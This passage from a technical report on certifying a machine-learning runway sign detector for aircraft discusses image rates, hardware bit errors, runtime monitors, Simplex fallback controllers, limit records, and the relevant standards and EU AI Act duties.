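Pai takes his twelve answers from a 2024 safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues. He doesn't give the image rate, but twelve answers in 1.22 seconds is about ten a second. Dmitriev and colleagues' earlier classifier has a similar specification. Its camera delivers at least ten images a second, and its network answers within 100 milliseconds. The paper describes these numbers as arbitrary, so they only show that ten a second is plausible.

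Suppose the hardware team switches to a computer that handles only eight images a second. The available time allows for 9.8 images, so the systems team can count on only nine. The component still needs six detections, so the network can miss three images instead of six. At a miss rate of 0.1, Pai's binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 8 in 1,000, up from 5 in 100,000. The network's recall hasn't changed, but the component now fails over 40 times as often as its target allows.

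The delay between an image and its answer also uses some of the 1.22 seconds. The next table includes the 100-millisecond limit from earlier sections and uses the same formula, so it assumes that misses are independent. The delay and the changes in image rate and speed are illustrative, and the calculations are the author's own.

| Images per second | Delay | Top taxi speed | Answers in time | Failures per 10,000 approaches (target: 2) |
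|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 30 knots | 12 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 100 ms | 30 knots | 11 | 3 |
| 8 | None | 30 knots | 9 | 83 |
| 8 | 100 ms | 30 knots | 8 | 381 |
| 8 | 100 ms | 28 knots | 12 | 0.5 |

The second row shows that the target can't be met with a delay of 100 milliseconds, even at ten images a second. The systems team needs to find out whether the 2024 assessment already allows for this delay.

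An easy solution, shown in the last row, is to taxi 2 knots slower, which shortens the reaction and braking distances and gives the slower computer enough time for twelve answers. The systems team could instead confirm a sign after four detections out of nine, which would bring failures down to 0.6 in 10,000 without any delay. But if the network wrongly detects a sign in 5% of images without one, as in an earlier example, false confirmations would be nearly 60 times as likely as under the original rule.

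The hardware team must therefore guarantee a minimum image rate that holds on a hot day with every other program running. An average of ten images a second would not show the approaches on which the computer overheats and drops to eight.

### When the computer itself makes a mistake

Cosmic radiation, electrical noise and ageing can all flip a bit in a computer, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The effect depends on which bit it is. In single precision, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, but flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into 1.7 × 10³⁸. In an 8-bit format with steps of 1/128, no single flip can change a weight by more than 1, so fixed-point arithmetic also limits this kind of damage. (These are the author's own calculations.)

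A flipped bit in a stored weight can affect every answer until the computer reloads the network, so all twelve answers on an approach could be wrong together, just as they could in low sun. If the flipped bit is in an image, it affects at most that image's answer, and the confirmation logic can usually tolerate one miss.

Engineers measure the rate of such errors by putting a chip in a beam of neutrons, which compresses years of exposure into hours. They divide the number of errors by the number of neutrons per square centimetre, and multiply the result by the neutron intensity in service. Suppose 10 billion neutrons per square centimetre cause 50 errors in the memory that holds the weights. With 10 neutrons per square centimetre an hour on the ground and 3,000 at cruising altitude, the rates are 5 errors in 100 million hours on the ground and 1.5 in 100,000 hours in the air. (The numbers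 are illustrative, but radiation at cruising altitude really is hundreds of times stronger.)

The sign detector works only on the ground, but its weights may be in memory throughout the flight. Over Pai's average flight of four hours, the cruising rate gives a probability of 6 in 100,000 that the aircraft lands with an error in the network. That is 30% of the component's failure target. If the computer reloads the weights after landing, the probability of a new error during ten minutes of taxiing is less than 1 in 100 million.

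Many of these errors don't change the component's answers. To find out how many do, engineers flip bits on purpose and count how often the component then fails to confirm a sign. If 200 of 10,000 flips cause this failure, the 6 in 100,000 becomes 1.2 in a million (again illustrative). The estimate applies only to the bits and images tested, so the model team should repeat the experiment after retraining.

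The systems team also has to decide where to count these failures. Pai's fault tree has one entry for random hardware failures and another for the sign detection component, and a corrupted weight could belong to either. He assumes that data isn't corrupted on its way from the camera to the cockpit, but that assumption doesn't cover weights in memory. Without an agreement, the hardware and model teams could each assume that the other has counted these failures.

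Silent data corruption is a wrong result that comes without any error signal. Radiation can cause it, and so can a defective processor that passed its factory tests but occasionally miscalculates, perhaps only with certain instructions at certain temperatures. Engineers therefore have to look for it by repeating calculations whose answers they already know. Operators of large data centres have found defective processors this way.

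The computers that run identical copies of a trained network are not themselves identical. If the hardware team tests 300 computers and finds no defects, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of all such computers could still be defective. If 1% were defective and the defect made the network miss every sign, the fleet would fail on 100 approaches in 10,000, or 50 times the target (author's calculation). The hardware team should therefore test every computer, rather than a sample, before installation and again at intervals, because some defects develop with age.

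Error-correcting memory removes part of the problem. A common design stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, which lets it correct one wrong bit and detect two. Three or more wrong bits can escape detection, or the memory may "correct" them to another wrong value. The check bits also protect only data in the memory, so they don't detect a score that the processor miscalculated before storing it.

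Detected errors can also cause failures. If the computer finds two wrong bits and takes 2 seconds to restart (an illustrative figure), the component misses the entire 1.22 seconds it has to confirm a sign.

A second computer helps with some faults. Dmitriev and colleagues require the two networks in their 2023 runway sign classifier to run on different electronic hardware. A monitor compares the type and position of the signs the networks report and blocks the output if they disagree, so a fault in one computer is unlikely to make the classifier report a false sign.

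The same arrangement makes missed signs more likely, because both networks have to find the sign. If each missed 10% of images independently, the pair would miss 19%, and the component would fail to confirm about 29 signs in 10,000 (author's calculation with Pai's formula and rule). If a missed sign is the main danger, the systems team would have to make the alert warn the crew when the networks disagree, rather than stay silent.

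### The hardware team's part of the limit record

These entries assume the hardware team chose fixed-point arithmetic for the whole network. All values except the overflow limit calculated earlier are illustrative.

| Field | Entry | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Processor model, library version, power setting and a batch size of 1 | Enforced by a check at start-up |
| Number format | 8-bit weights and inputs, 32-bit sums | Proven not to overflow with up to 133,144 products per sum |
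| Order of addition | Any order, with the same result | Proven as long as no sum overflows |
| Difference from the model team's scores | Largest difference 0.004 on 10,000 images | Measured |
| Image rate | At least 10 a second, with the processor at up to 70 °C and all other programs running | Measured |
| Age of an answer | At most 100 ms | Enforced by discarding late answers |
| Late answers | 0.1% of all answers, and no more than two on any of 15,000 approaches | Measured |
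| Errors in stored weights | 1.5 in 100,000 hours in the air, 5 in 100 million on the ground | Measured in a neutron beam, with assumed radiation levels |
| Memory protection | Corrects one wrong bit in 64 and detects two, but doesn't cover the processor's calculations | Proven for the code, assumed for the circuits |
| Defective processors | Known calculations repeated on every computer before installation and once a year | Measured |
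| Restart after a detected error | Longest observed time 2 s | Measured |
| Place in the fault tree | Corrupted weights count as random hardware failures | Agreed with the systems team |

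## Specifying runtime detectors and output limits

Tests before delivery cannot show whether the camera's lens is clean on a given day, so the aircraft needs a runtime detector, a check during operation that signals when a condition or an output is outside its limits. It also needs a fallback, the safe action that follows the signal.

*Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon University textbook, illustrates the idea with a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure will be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve can prevent the explosion even if the walls are thin. The chapter treats every learned model as an unreliable part and advises engineers to put safeguards outside the model.

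Five kinds of check could protect the sign detector:

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor health | A dirty lens or a frozen image | A clear image that the network misreads |
| Declared conditions | Sun too close to the line of sight, or taxiing too fast | Conditions that nobody listed or no sensor measures |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Images unlike those in training, such as heavy snow | Familiar-looking images that the network gets wrong |
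| The network's own uncertainty | Scores near the threshold, or unusual values inside the network | Confident errors |
| Consistency | A sign that vanishes between two images, or two cameras that disagree | A sign that the network misses in every image, or that both cameras miss |

### Flight tests of declared conditions

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested such checks on a drone at the German Aerospace Center. The drone's network detects people on a landing site so that an air taxi won't land on them. The network's ODD covers heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical.

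The team made twelve flights, all but the first over mannequins. It deliberately left the ODD on several flights, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. It then labelled 587 of the 6,993 images. Across all flights, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. Within the ODD, these figures rose to 87% and 96%.

This is good evidence that height, speed and camera angle affect this network's performance. The size of the improvement depends on how often the team chose to leave the ODD, so it doesn't predict the benefit in normal service. Even within the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, and no check on declared conditions would have flagged those misses.

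On the last flight, the team covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape. The drone flew at a permitted height and speed with the camera vertical, so the flight should not have triggered the checks on those conditions. Of the four image properties the team measured, brightness, saturation and entropy (used here to indicate contrast) were much the same with and without tape. Only the share of the image made up of edges differed clearly. It was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the others.

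A threshold between those two values would have separated the images perfectly. But the test covers only one heavy blur on one flight, and images taken through a thin film of dirt might fall on either side of it.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined three checks on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the declared conditions. The second flagged images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or edges were unusual compared with the training images. The third checked for unusual values inside the network.

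Without any check, the network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The three checks together rejected about half of these, so undetected errors fell to 10.5% of all images. The checks also rejected correct outputs on 31.1% of all images.

The gain is smaller than it looks. Of the images that passed all three checks, 17.7% still contained an error. The pilot would lose 41% of the network's answers, and the remaining ones would be only slightly more reliable. The internal check alone would bring the error rate among accepted images down to 18.1% while rejecting only 11% of images. (These are the author's own calculations from the published results.)

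A useful check rejects wrong answers much more often than right ones. The next table applies this test to two of the checks, on the original images and on altered copies (author's calculations from Dario and colleagues' results):

| Images | Network's answers that are wrong | Unfamiliar-input check: wrong answers rejected | Unfamiliar-input check: right answers rejected | Internal check: wrong answers rejected | Internal check: right answers rejected |
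|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

The unfamiliar-input check rejects right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. It detects changes in the images, but not whether the network still answers correctly. Dario and colleagues accept many rejections of altered images because such images are rare. That makes sense for a broken camera, but at an airport with frequent fog, crews could lose the function for whole mornings. The researchers consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

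The internal check does better on unaltered images but badly in heavy noise. It examines the boxes the network draws around runways, so it may have little to examine when the network draws none. A sign detector that reports "no sign" poses the same problem.

The unfamiliar-input check in this experiment was deliberately simple, but more elaborate ones have also predicted misses poorly. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested three established methods on a network that detects people in everyday photographs. They measured how often each method ranked an image with a missed person as more suspicious than an image with no missed person. The three methods scored between 52.5% and 54.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

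Their own method scored 92.9%. It compares values inside the detector with those from a second, general-purpose vision network, and learns from labelled examples of the detector's failures. With the threshold set to reject 5% of good images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in accepted images, up from 64.3% without the check.

The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the three established ones were not given examples of failures. A simpler method that was given them reached 69.1%. Performance also drops on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%, and across six unusual kinds of image it averaged 34.2%. The paper's conclusion nevertheless gives 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images.

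The sign detector's model team should train and test a check on the network's actual misses, and measure the delay it adds. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't measure the delay, although their method runs a second large network. They suggest checking only some of the images in a video, but checking every sixth image would give the sign detector only two checks per approach.

### What gets past a detector

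Suppose an aircraft leaves the component's declared conditions once in 100 hours. When it does, the component fails harmfully 30% of the time, and the detector misses 5% of those failures. The remaining risk is:

0.01 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.00015 per hour, or 1.5 in 10,000

(All the figures in this part are illustrative, and the calculations are the author's own.) The 5% has to be the detector's miss rate among cases in which the component fails. Detector test reports often give a different figure, the share of all departures from the declared conditions that the detector misses. If 300 out of 1,000 departures lead to a harmful failure, a detector with an overall miss rate of 5% misses 50 departures, and all 50 could be among the 300. The risk would then be 5 in 10,000, more than three times as high as if the detector missed only 5% of the 300.

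The risk can be higher if the detector was tested on easy cases. For example, a team might test a blur detector with thick tape, even though the network already fails behind a thin film of oil that the detector barely registers. If the detector misses 30% of the component's failures, the risk is 9 in 10,000, six times the original figure.

By the rule of three, a team needs about 60 independent failures, all caught by the detector, to show that its miss rate is at most 5%. At three harmful failures per 1,000 hours, collecting 60 would take about 20,000 hours of operation, so the team has to stage failures, as the German team did with its tape.

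The calculation also assumes that the fallback always works. If it fails once in 100 times, the risk rises by another 0.3 in 10,000.

False alarms need their own figure, preferably per hour. Even a detector that raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of its checks will raise 360 in 100 hours if it checks once a second. In that time, the aircraft leaves its declared conditions only once. Crews would soon ignore the detector, and the fallback would then fail far more often than once in 100 times.

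### Whether the fallback comes in time

A detector helps only if:

detection delay + fallback time ≤ time to harm

For the sign detector, the time to harm ends when the aircraft can no longer stop before the sign. Suppose mud hits the lens when the aircraft is 100 metres from the sign and moving at 30 knots. Braking takes about 20 metres, so the crew must apply the brakes within 5.2 seconds.

The blur detector waits for ten blurred images in a row, which takes 1 second. The fallback switches off the alert and tells the crew, who need 5 seconds to read the message and start looking for signs themselves. Pai allows another 3 seconds for the reaction to a sign. That adds up to 9 seconds, so the fallback comes too late. It works only if the blur begins at least 159 metres before the sign. (The detector's delay and the 5 seconds are illustrative, and the calculations the author's own.)

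Requiring fewer blurred images would save time but cause more false alarms. Even with no detection delay, the crew's 8 seconds would be too long for mud at 100 metres. The systems team therefore has to record late blur as a case the detector doesn't cover.

Low sun is easier because it is predictable. If the computer has the taxi route, it can calculate the sun's direction after the next turn and warn the crew before they get there. For conditions that change gradually, such as visibility, Torens and colleagues suggest warning levels inside the limit to give the pilot time to prepare.

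### What the limit record needs for each detector

In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks for systems that can monitor whether inputs stay within the specified ranges and distribution, and whether outputs stay within performance and confidence limits. Users must also learn of unsafe conditions early enough to act. Torens and colleagues quote these objectives and note that they apply to system design. Whoever writes the record has to turn them into figures that another team can use.

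These entries for two detectors are illustrative, apart from the 159 metres calculated above:

| Entry | Blurred lens | Low sun |
|---|---|---|
| What it detects | Edge share below 0.05 in ten images in a row | Sun predicted within 27° of the camera's line of sight (the limit is 25°) |
| Miss rate | At most 5% with 95% confidence, from 60 staged network failures and no misses | None if the predicted heading is within 2° |
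| False alarms | One in 200 hours of taxiing | On 2% of approaches |
| Delay | 1 second | None, because the warning comes before the turn |
| Test conditions | Oil, water and dust on the lens, at 12 airports in daylight | Recorded routes at the same 12 airports |
| Fallback | Switch off the alert and tell the crew | Switch off the alert and tell the crew |
| Who responds | The crew looks for signs, and a mechanic cleans the lens before the next flight | The crew looks for signs |
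| Not covered | Blur that begins less than 159 metres from a sign | A change of route after the calculation |

The 2° margin between 25° and 27° allows for heading error. It causes some of the false alarms, so the systems team can decide whether a better heading sensor is worth the cost.

The detector also needs the same scrutiny as other safety equipment. In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) describe monitors they built for Volocopter's electric aircraft. They explain that the monitor has to follow strict aeronautical standards because the aircraft's safety depends on it. In the German flight tests, the monitor and the network shared one computer, which the team chose for research and wouldn't defend for certification. If that computer overheated, the aircraft could lose both at once.

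### Limiting what the output can do

Unlike a detector, which lowers a probability, an output limiter can enforce a maximum. Suppose a network controls the automatic braking that Pai leaves out of his analysis, and a few lines of code cap its braking commands at 2 m/s². Whatever the network outputs, the command that reaches the brakes never exceeds that limit. The proof concerns only those few lines, so it would hold even for a network with random weights.

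The code has to handle every possible input, including invalid ones. Computers represent the result of an undefined calculation with a special value called "not a number". Checking whether this value is greater than 2 returns false, so a limiter that only checks for values above 2 would pass it to the brakes.

A limiter also restricts correct commands, so the systems team must check that the system can still do its job. From 30 knots, braking at 2 m/s² takes about 60 metres. Automatic braking needs no pilot reaction, so 66 of Pai's 85 metres remain after the time for detection, and the aircraft can stop. With a limit of 1.5 m/s², it would need 79 metres and pass the sign. (The limits are illustrative and the calculations the author's own.)

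Limiting a command doesn't necessarily limit its effects over time. If a limiter kept the heading of an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots within 5 degrees of the taxiway's direction, the aircraft could still drift sideways at 1.3 metres a second and be 8 metres off the centre line after 6 seconds. (These figures are illustrative too.) To prevent this, the protection has to take into account where the aircraft is going and be able to take over.

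### Letting a simple controller take over

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the three parts of the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system but carries no guarantee. A safe controller is simple enough to verify, and a monitor switches control between the two. The American aviation standard ASTM F3269-21 recommends a similar arrangement of a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function.

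Suppose a network controls an aircraft's speed as it approaches a stop line, and the aircraft can't exceed 30 knots. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 19.8 metres. The monitor checks the distance ten times a second, and the aircraft can travel 1.5 metres between checks. If the monitor hands over to the safe controller whenever less than 21.4 metres remain, the aircraft always stops before the line, whatever the network does. (This example is illustrative and the arithmetic is the author's own.)

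Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, set out the assumptions behind such a guarantee:

- Every action that the monitor approves really is safe.
- The system starts in a state from which a safe action exists, and each safe action leads to another such state.
- The conditions behind both of these assumptions hold at that moment.

The action that reaches the vehicle is either one that the monitor approved, which is safe by the first assumption, or the safe controller's own action, which is safe by the second. This proof does not depend on the network's accuracy, so a team can prove a worst-case bound without verifying the network itself.

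In the stop-line example, the third assumption is the most likely to fail. If a wet surface halves the braking, the aircraft needs about 40 metres to stop and overshoots the line by about 20 (author's calculation). The 21.4 metres therefore belong in the limit record along with the assumed braking, the accuracy of the measured position and the time between checks.

A safe system can be useless if its backup controller takes over too often. Bansal and colleagues reduce takeovers by feeding back which limit the network's proposal broke and having the network generate another. The monitor also checks the new proposal, so the guarantee still holds. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable. If the conditions for switching in each direction are too similar, control can keep passing back and forth,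 so the record should state both conditions. Torens and colleagues found that the ASTM standard leaves the switching thresholds to the user.

### Why a limiter can't restore a missed sign

Simplex can protect some perception systems too. In an earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on, a conventional program looks for obstacles in data from a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A geometric argument shows that the program will detect any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. Engineers can use this bound to calculate a maximum safe speed. If the car's network misses such an obstacle, the program stops the car.

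This guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is. A lidar program could establish that a board is beside the taxiway, but it may be unable to tell a "No Entry" sign from a harmless direction sign because the two can have the same shape. If the program stopped the aircraft at every board, taxiing would be almost impossible.

The sign detector's outputs cannot solve this problem. When the network misses a sign, it reports "no sign", the same valid value it gives on an empty taxiway. A limiter can discard invalid scores or late answers, but it has no information from which to reconstruct the sign. Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem with a perception system that omits a pedestrian, where all the later reasoning can be formally correct and still be wrong about the world.

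To recover a missed sign, the systems team needs a second source of information. The aircraft could compare its position with an airport map and alert the crew near every mapped "No Entry" sign, even if the network reports nothing. This would work in low sun and with a dirty lens, but it would miss a temporary sign put up after the last map update. The map would need its own entry in the limit record, with its age, its position error and the person responsible for updating it.

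## Writing the record and handing it over

The sign detector's limits are still scattered across three teams. The model team has test results, the hardware team has timings, and the systems team has the safety target and the runtime detectors. A limit record puts all of this in one place, with the support for each number and the team responsible for it.

This is a complete record for the component, as the teams might submit it for acceptance. The last column shows what comes from Pai's paper, and everything else is illustrative.

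| Entry | Content | Support | Owner | Taken from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Version 2.3, with a fingerprint for each file | Enforced by a check at start-up | Model | Nothing |
| Intended use | Alerts the crew to "No Entry" signs during taxiing, as a backup to the pilot's lookout; not for automatic braking | Assumed | Systems | All |
| Conditions | Condition table, version 3, including speeds up to 30 knots, signs within 85 m and the sun at least 25° from the line of sight | Assumed, with runtime detectors for some | Systems | 30 knots, 85 m |
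| Camera | Working, calibrated and within 3° of its calibrated position | Assumed; mechanics inspect it | Hardware | All but the 3° and the inspections |
| Confusable objects | None in the scene | Assumed | Systems | The assumption |
| Data path | No corruption, and images in the right order | Assumed | Systems | The assumption |
| Pre-processing | Adds nothing unwanted | Assumed | Model | The assumption |
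| Signs missed | At most 2 in 10,000 approaches | Measured: none in 15,000 independent approaches, 95% confidence | Model | The limit |
| Images missed | At most 10% in test and 12.4% in truth | Measured: 4.0%, with a 95% upper limit of 4.2% | Model | Both limits |
| False confirmations | At most 2 in 10,000 stretches of twelve images without a sign | Measured: none in 15,000 independent stretches, 95% confidence | Model | Nothing |
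| Confirmation rule | At least 6 detections in 12 answers, in any order | Proven for the code | Systems | The rule |
| Margin for measurement error | 1.2 percentage points | Measured: sampling error of 0.2 points | Model | 1.2 points |
| Margin for drift | 1.2 percentage points | Assumed | Systems | The total of 2.4 points for both margins |
| Computer | Named processor and library, 8-bit weights, 32-bit sums, batch size of 1 | Enforced by a check at start-up | Hardware | Nothing |
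| Image rate | At least 10 a second, with the processor at up to 70 °C | Measured | Hardware | Nothing |
| Age of an answer | At most 100 ms | Enforced by discarding late answers | Hardware | Nothing |
| Runtime detectors | Low sun and blurred lens, each with a miss rate, false-alarm rate and delay | Measured | Systems | Nothing |
| Fallback | Switches off the alert and tells the crew | Assumed: the crew starts looking for signs within 5 seconds | Systems | Nothing |
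| Known failures | The network finds only 36% of signs in a low sun; the fallback comes too late if blur begins less than 159 m from a sign | Measured and calculated | Model, systems | Nothing |
| Test cases | 500 recorded approaches, with an accepted range for each score | Measured on the model team's computer | Model | Nothing |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if a file changes or the conditions occur with different frequencies | Enforced for the date and files; the systems team tracks the frequencies | Systems | Nothing |

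The component confirmed every sign, so no approach can have had more than six misses in twelve. Even if correlation between images made the misses cluster as much as that allows, the upper limit would be only about 4.2% (author's calculation).

Eight of the 21 entries rest mainly on assumptions. If the camera slips or an airport puts up a confusing advertisement, the result of the test, 15,000 approaches without a failure, no longer applies to the component.

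### What existing formats leave out

Several groups have designed formats for this kind of information. The best known is the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and reports test results under conditions relevant to its intended use. The card covers the model but not the hardware around it.

*Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors* (Stewart, Warden and colleagues, 2023) proposes a broader format for devices that contain both a sensor and a network. The format includes the usual contents of an electronics datasheet, such as power requirements and physical dimensions. It also covers the training data, the model, privacy and security, environmental impact, and tests of the complete device in varying surroundings. Stewart and colleagues filled in the template for two devices that detect people, their own open design and a commercial product whose datasheet had to leave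 out the maker's trade secrets.

The tests of the complete device are the most useful addition for a systems team because they include the camera, computer and network together. But the template describes a finished product and has no section for recording a margin that two teams share or naming the team that must keep an assumption true.

Lewis and colleagues, whose interview study appears in the first section, criticized earlier formats for not accounting for the people who integrate and operate models, for being unreadable by programs, and for helping people choose a model rather than build a system with it. They therefore planned a set of "descriptors", data files with named attributes that a program can compare to test for a mismatch. The program might check that two values are equal, or run a chi-square test on the training data and the data in service.

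CMU SEI's *TEC*, the tool that grew out of this work, uses eight descriptors, which cover the system's context, raw data, data pipeline, training data, trained model, development environment, production environment and production data. A hardware team could record its computer under the production environment, but the camera, the runtime detectors and the fallback have no descriptors of their own.

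The assume-guarantee contract from the first section also gives a rule for joining components. Two of them fit together if the supplier's guarantee *G* implies the customer's assumption *A*:

*G* of the supplier ⇒ *A* of the customer

For a range of inputs, this means the supplied range must lie inside the accepted one. A network that accepts 3° is compatible with mechanics that keep the camera within 1°, but not with mechanics that can guarantee only 4°. The contract makes the dependence between teams explicit, but it doesn't give a reason to believe *G*. Pai cites later research that adds a measure of uncertainty about whether a component satisfies its contract.

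| Format | What it captures | What the sign detector would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Intended use and test results by condition | Camera, computer, runtime detectors and fallback |
| Datasheet for machine-learning sensors | The complete device, its model and its data | Owners of assumptions and margins |
| Software Engineering Institute descriptors | Context, data, model and computing environment, in a form that programs can compare | Camera, runtime detectors and fallback |
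| Assume-guarantee contract | What each side relies on and promises | Evidence, measurement error and version |

No single format covers the whole record. The teams can take the test results from a model card, the hardware entries from a datasheet, the file structure from the descriptors and the matching rule from contracts. They still have to state what kind of support each number has, which none of the four formats requires.

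### How car makers pass on assumptions

Car makers often buy parts that a supplier designed before knowing which car they would go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier imagines a typical car, works out what safety requirements the part would have to meet in it, and designs the part accordingly. It also writes down what it expects from the rest of the car.

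A car maker that buys the part has to check these assumptions against the real vehicle. Suppose a camera maker assumes that the car's computer will notice a frozen image within 50 milliseconds, but the computer checks only every 200 milliseconds. The car maker can't use the camera maker's safety evidence as it stands. It can change the computer, ask for a different camera, or show that the delay does no harm.

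This procedure works well when a supplier can list everything the part depends on. A learned component also depends on the mix of light, weather and places in its training data, which the supplier may not fully understand.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses this gap. It covers hardware faults and design errors, as well as networks that work as built but whose output isn't good enough. It applies to series-production road vehicles except mopeds, and doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO already lists it as due for revision.

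In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example from BSI, the British standards body, Hawkins (2025) shows what ISO/PAS 8800 asks of the supplier of a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. The developers must tell the team responsible for the surrounding system about any safety requirement that the component doesn't fully meet, or meets for only part of its input space. They must also list the component's known weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, as the sign detector's entry for known failures does.

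The car's safety analysis leads to three requirements. The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres, locate it to within 1.2 metres, and rarely report a sign that isn't there. The developers then replace all three with one test score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. Hawkins notes that the developers must justify this threshold against each of the three requirements. A team given only the 0.90 score couldn't work out how many signs the network misses, so a limit record should report the three results separately.

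The example also has some of the problems that a record must prevent. The requirement on false detections says that the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that the network must report no stop sign in more than 99% of frames without one. Read literally, the requirement would allow false detections in up to 99% of those frames.

Fog causes a different problem because the condition table describes it as none, low, medium or high, while the robustness test measures haze on a numerical scale. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze of 0.5, but without a mapping between the two scales, nobody can tell whether it copes with high fog. If high fog corresponds to a haze of 0.7, the network meets its requirement for only part of the input space, and the developers have to report this.

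In the example, the car will drive in Britain, but the training images were taken in Germany with a different camera. Hawkins has the developers remove signs that aren't used in Britain and confirm that the two cameras have the same resolution and comparable performance. These steps are sensible, but removing German signs doesn't add any missing British ones. *Machine Learning Sensors* (Warden, Stewart and colleagues, 2022) lists other properties in which cameras differ, including field of view, shutter time, white balance and automatic exposure. A record should give figures for these properties instead of describing the cameras' performance as "comparable".

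The data are also sparser than their total suggests. The six conditions in the table have 1,728 combinations, and the developers want samples of each viable one. They start with about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign. That is about 1,200 images per class, or less than one per combination. (Both calculations are this report's.) Experts can rule out some combinations, and the developers add artificial rain, fog and glare, so the record should state how many images of each condition are artificial.

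### The aviation standard is still a draft

Aviation has no published equivalent of ISO/PAS 8800. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has been working since 2019 on a document called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. At the time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish the document in June 2026.

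They missed that date. EUROCAE's page for the committee, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The committee also plans a companion document of use cases, whose target has moved from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027. Pai discussed his method with committee members and says that elements of it have informed their work.

A team building the sign detector now can use the draft as a guide but can't claim to comply with a standard that doesn't exist yet. The team should record the draft's date, just as it records which issue of EASA's guidance it used.

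### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this documentation a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy, the hardware it needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must declare the accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions.

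These duties match many entries in the limit record, but neither article mentions a confidence limit or a sample size. A provider could declare a recall of 92% without saying whether it tested 100 images or 100,000.

Article 13 concerns what the provider tells the organisation that uses the system, such as an airline. Article 25(4) concerns the earlier handover from a component's supplier to the provider. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that Article 25(4) covers suppliers of models, tools, services and other components. The supplier and provider must have a written agreement that specifies the information and technical help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A limit record could be an annex to that agreement.

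The duty doesn't apply to suppliers who publish free and open-source tools or components, unless these are general-purpose AI models. If a network runs on an open-source numerical library, there may be no one who has to tell the provider when the library starts adding numbers in a different order.

A company can also take on a provider's duties for a system it didn't build. Under the European Commission's *Article 25* (2026), this can happen when the company puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The company then needs the original developer's limits, and the original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information.

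A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as safety components for managing road traffic, must comply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. High-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft and cars. Instead, EU bodies have to take the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 15, into account when they write the rules for those industries. EASA's proposed rules, described in an earlier section, are part of this work. Article 25 isn't one of the high-risk requirements, so the companies behind the sign detector shouldn't count on the law to make them sign a written agreement. They should put the duty to supply a limit record into their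 own contracts.

### Accepting a record

Before accepting the component, the systems team should check that each assumption in the record has an owner and a matching guarantee. The assumption about camera angle has both, but no one guarantees that airports contain no confusable objects. The test for false confirmations gives some evidence about the airports where the model team recorded images, but none about new ones. The systems team must either find more evidence or accept the remaining risk in writing.

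Next, a program checks the units and ranges. The image rate might look like this in the data file:

```
{ "id": "HW-2", "quantity": "image_rate",
  "min": 10, "unit": "1/s",
  "support": "measured", "owner": "hardware",
  "evidence": "timing-report-12" }
```

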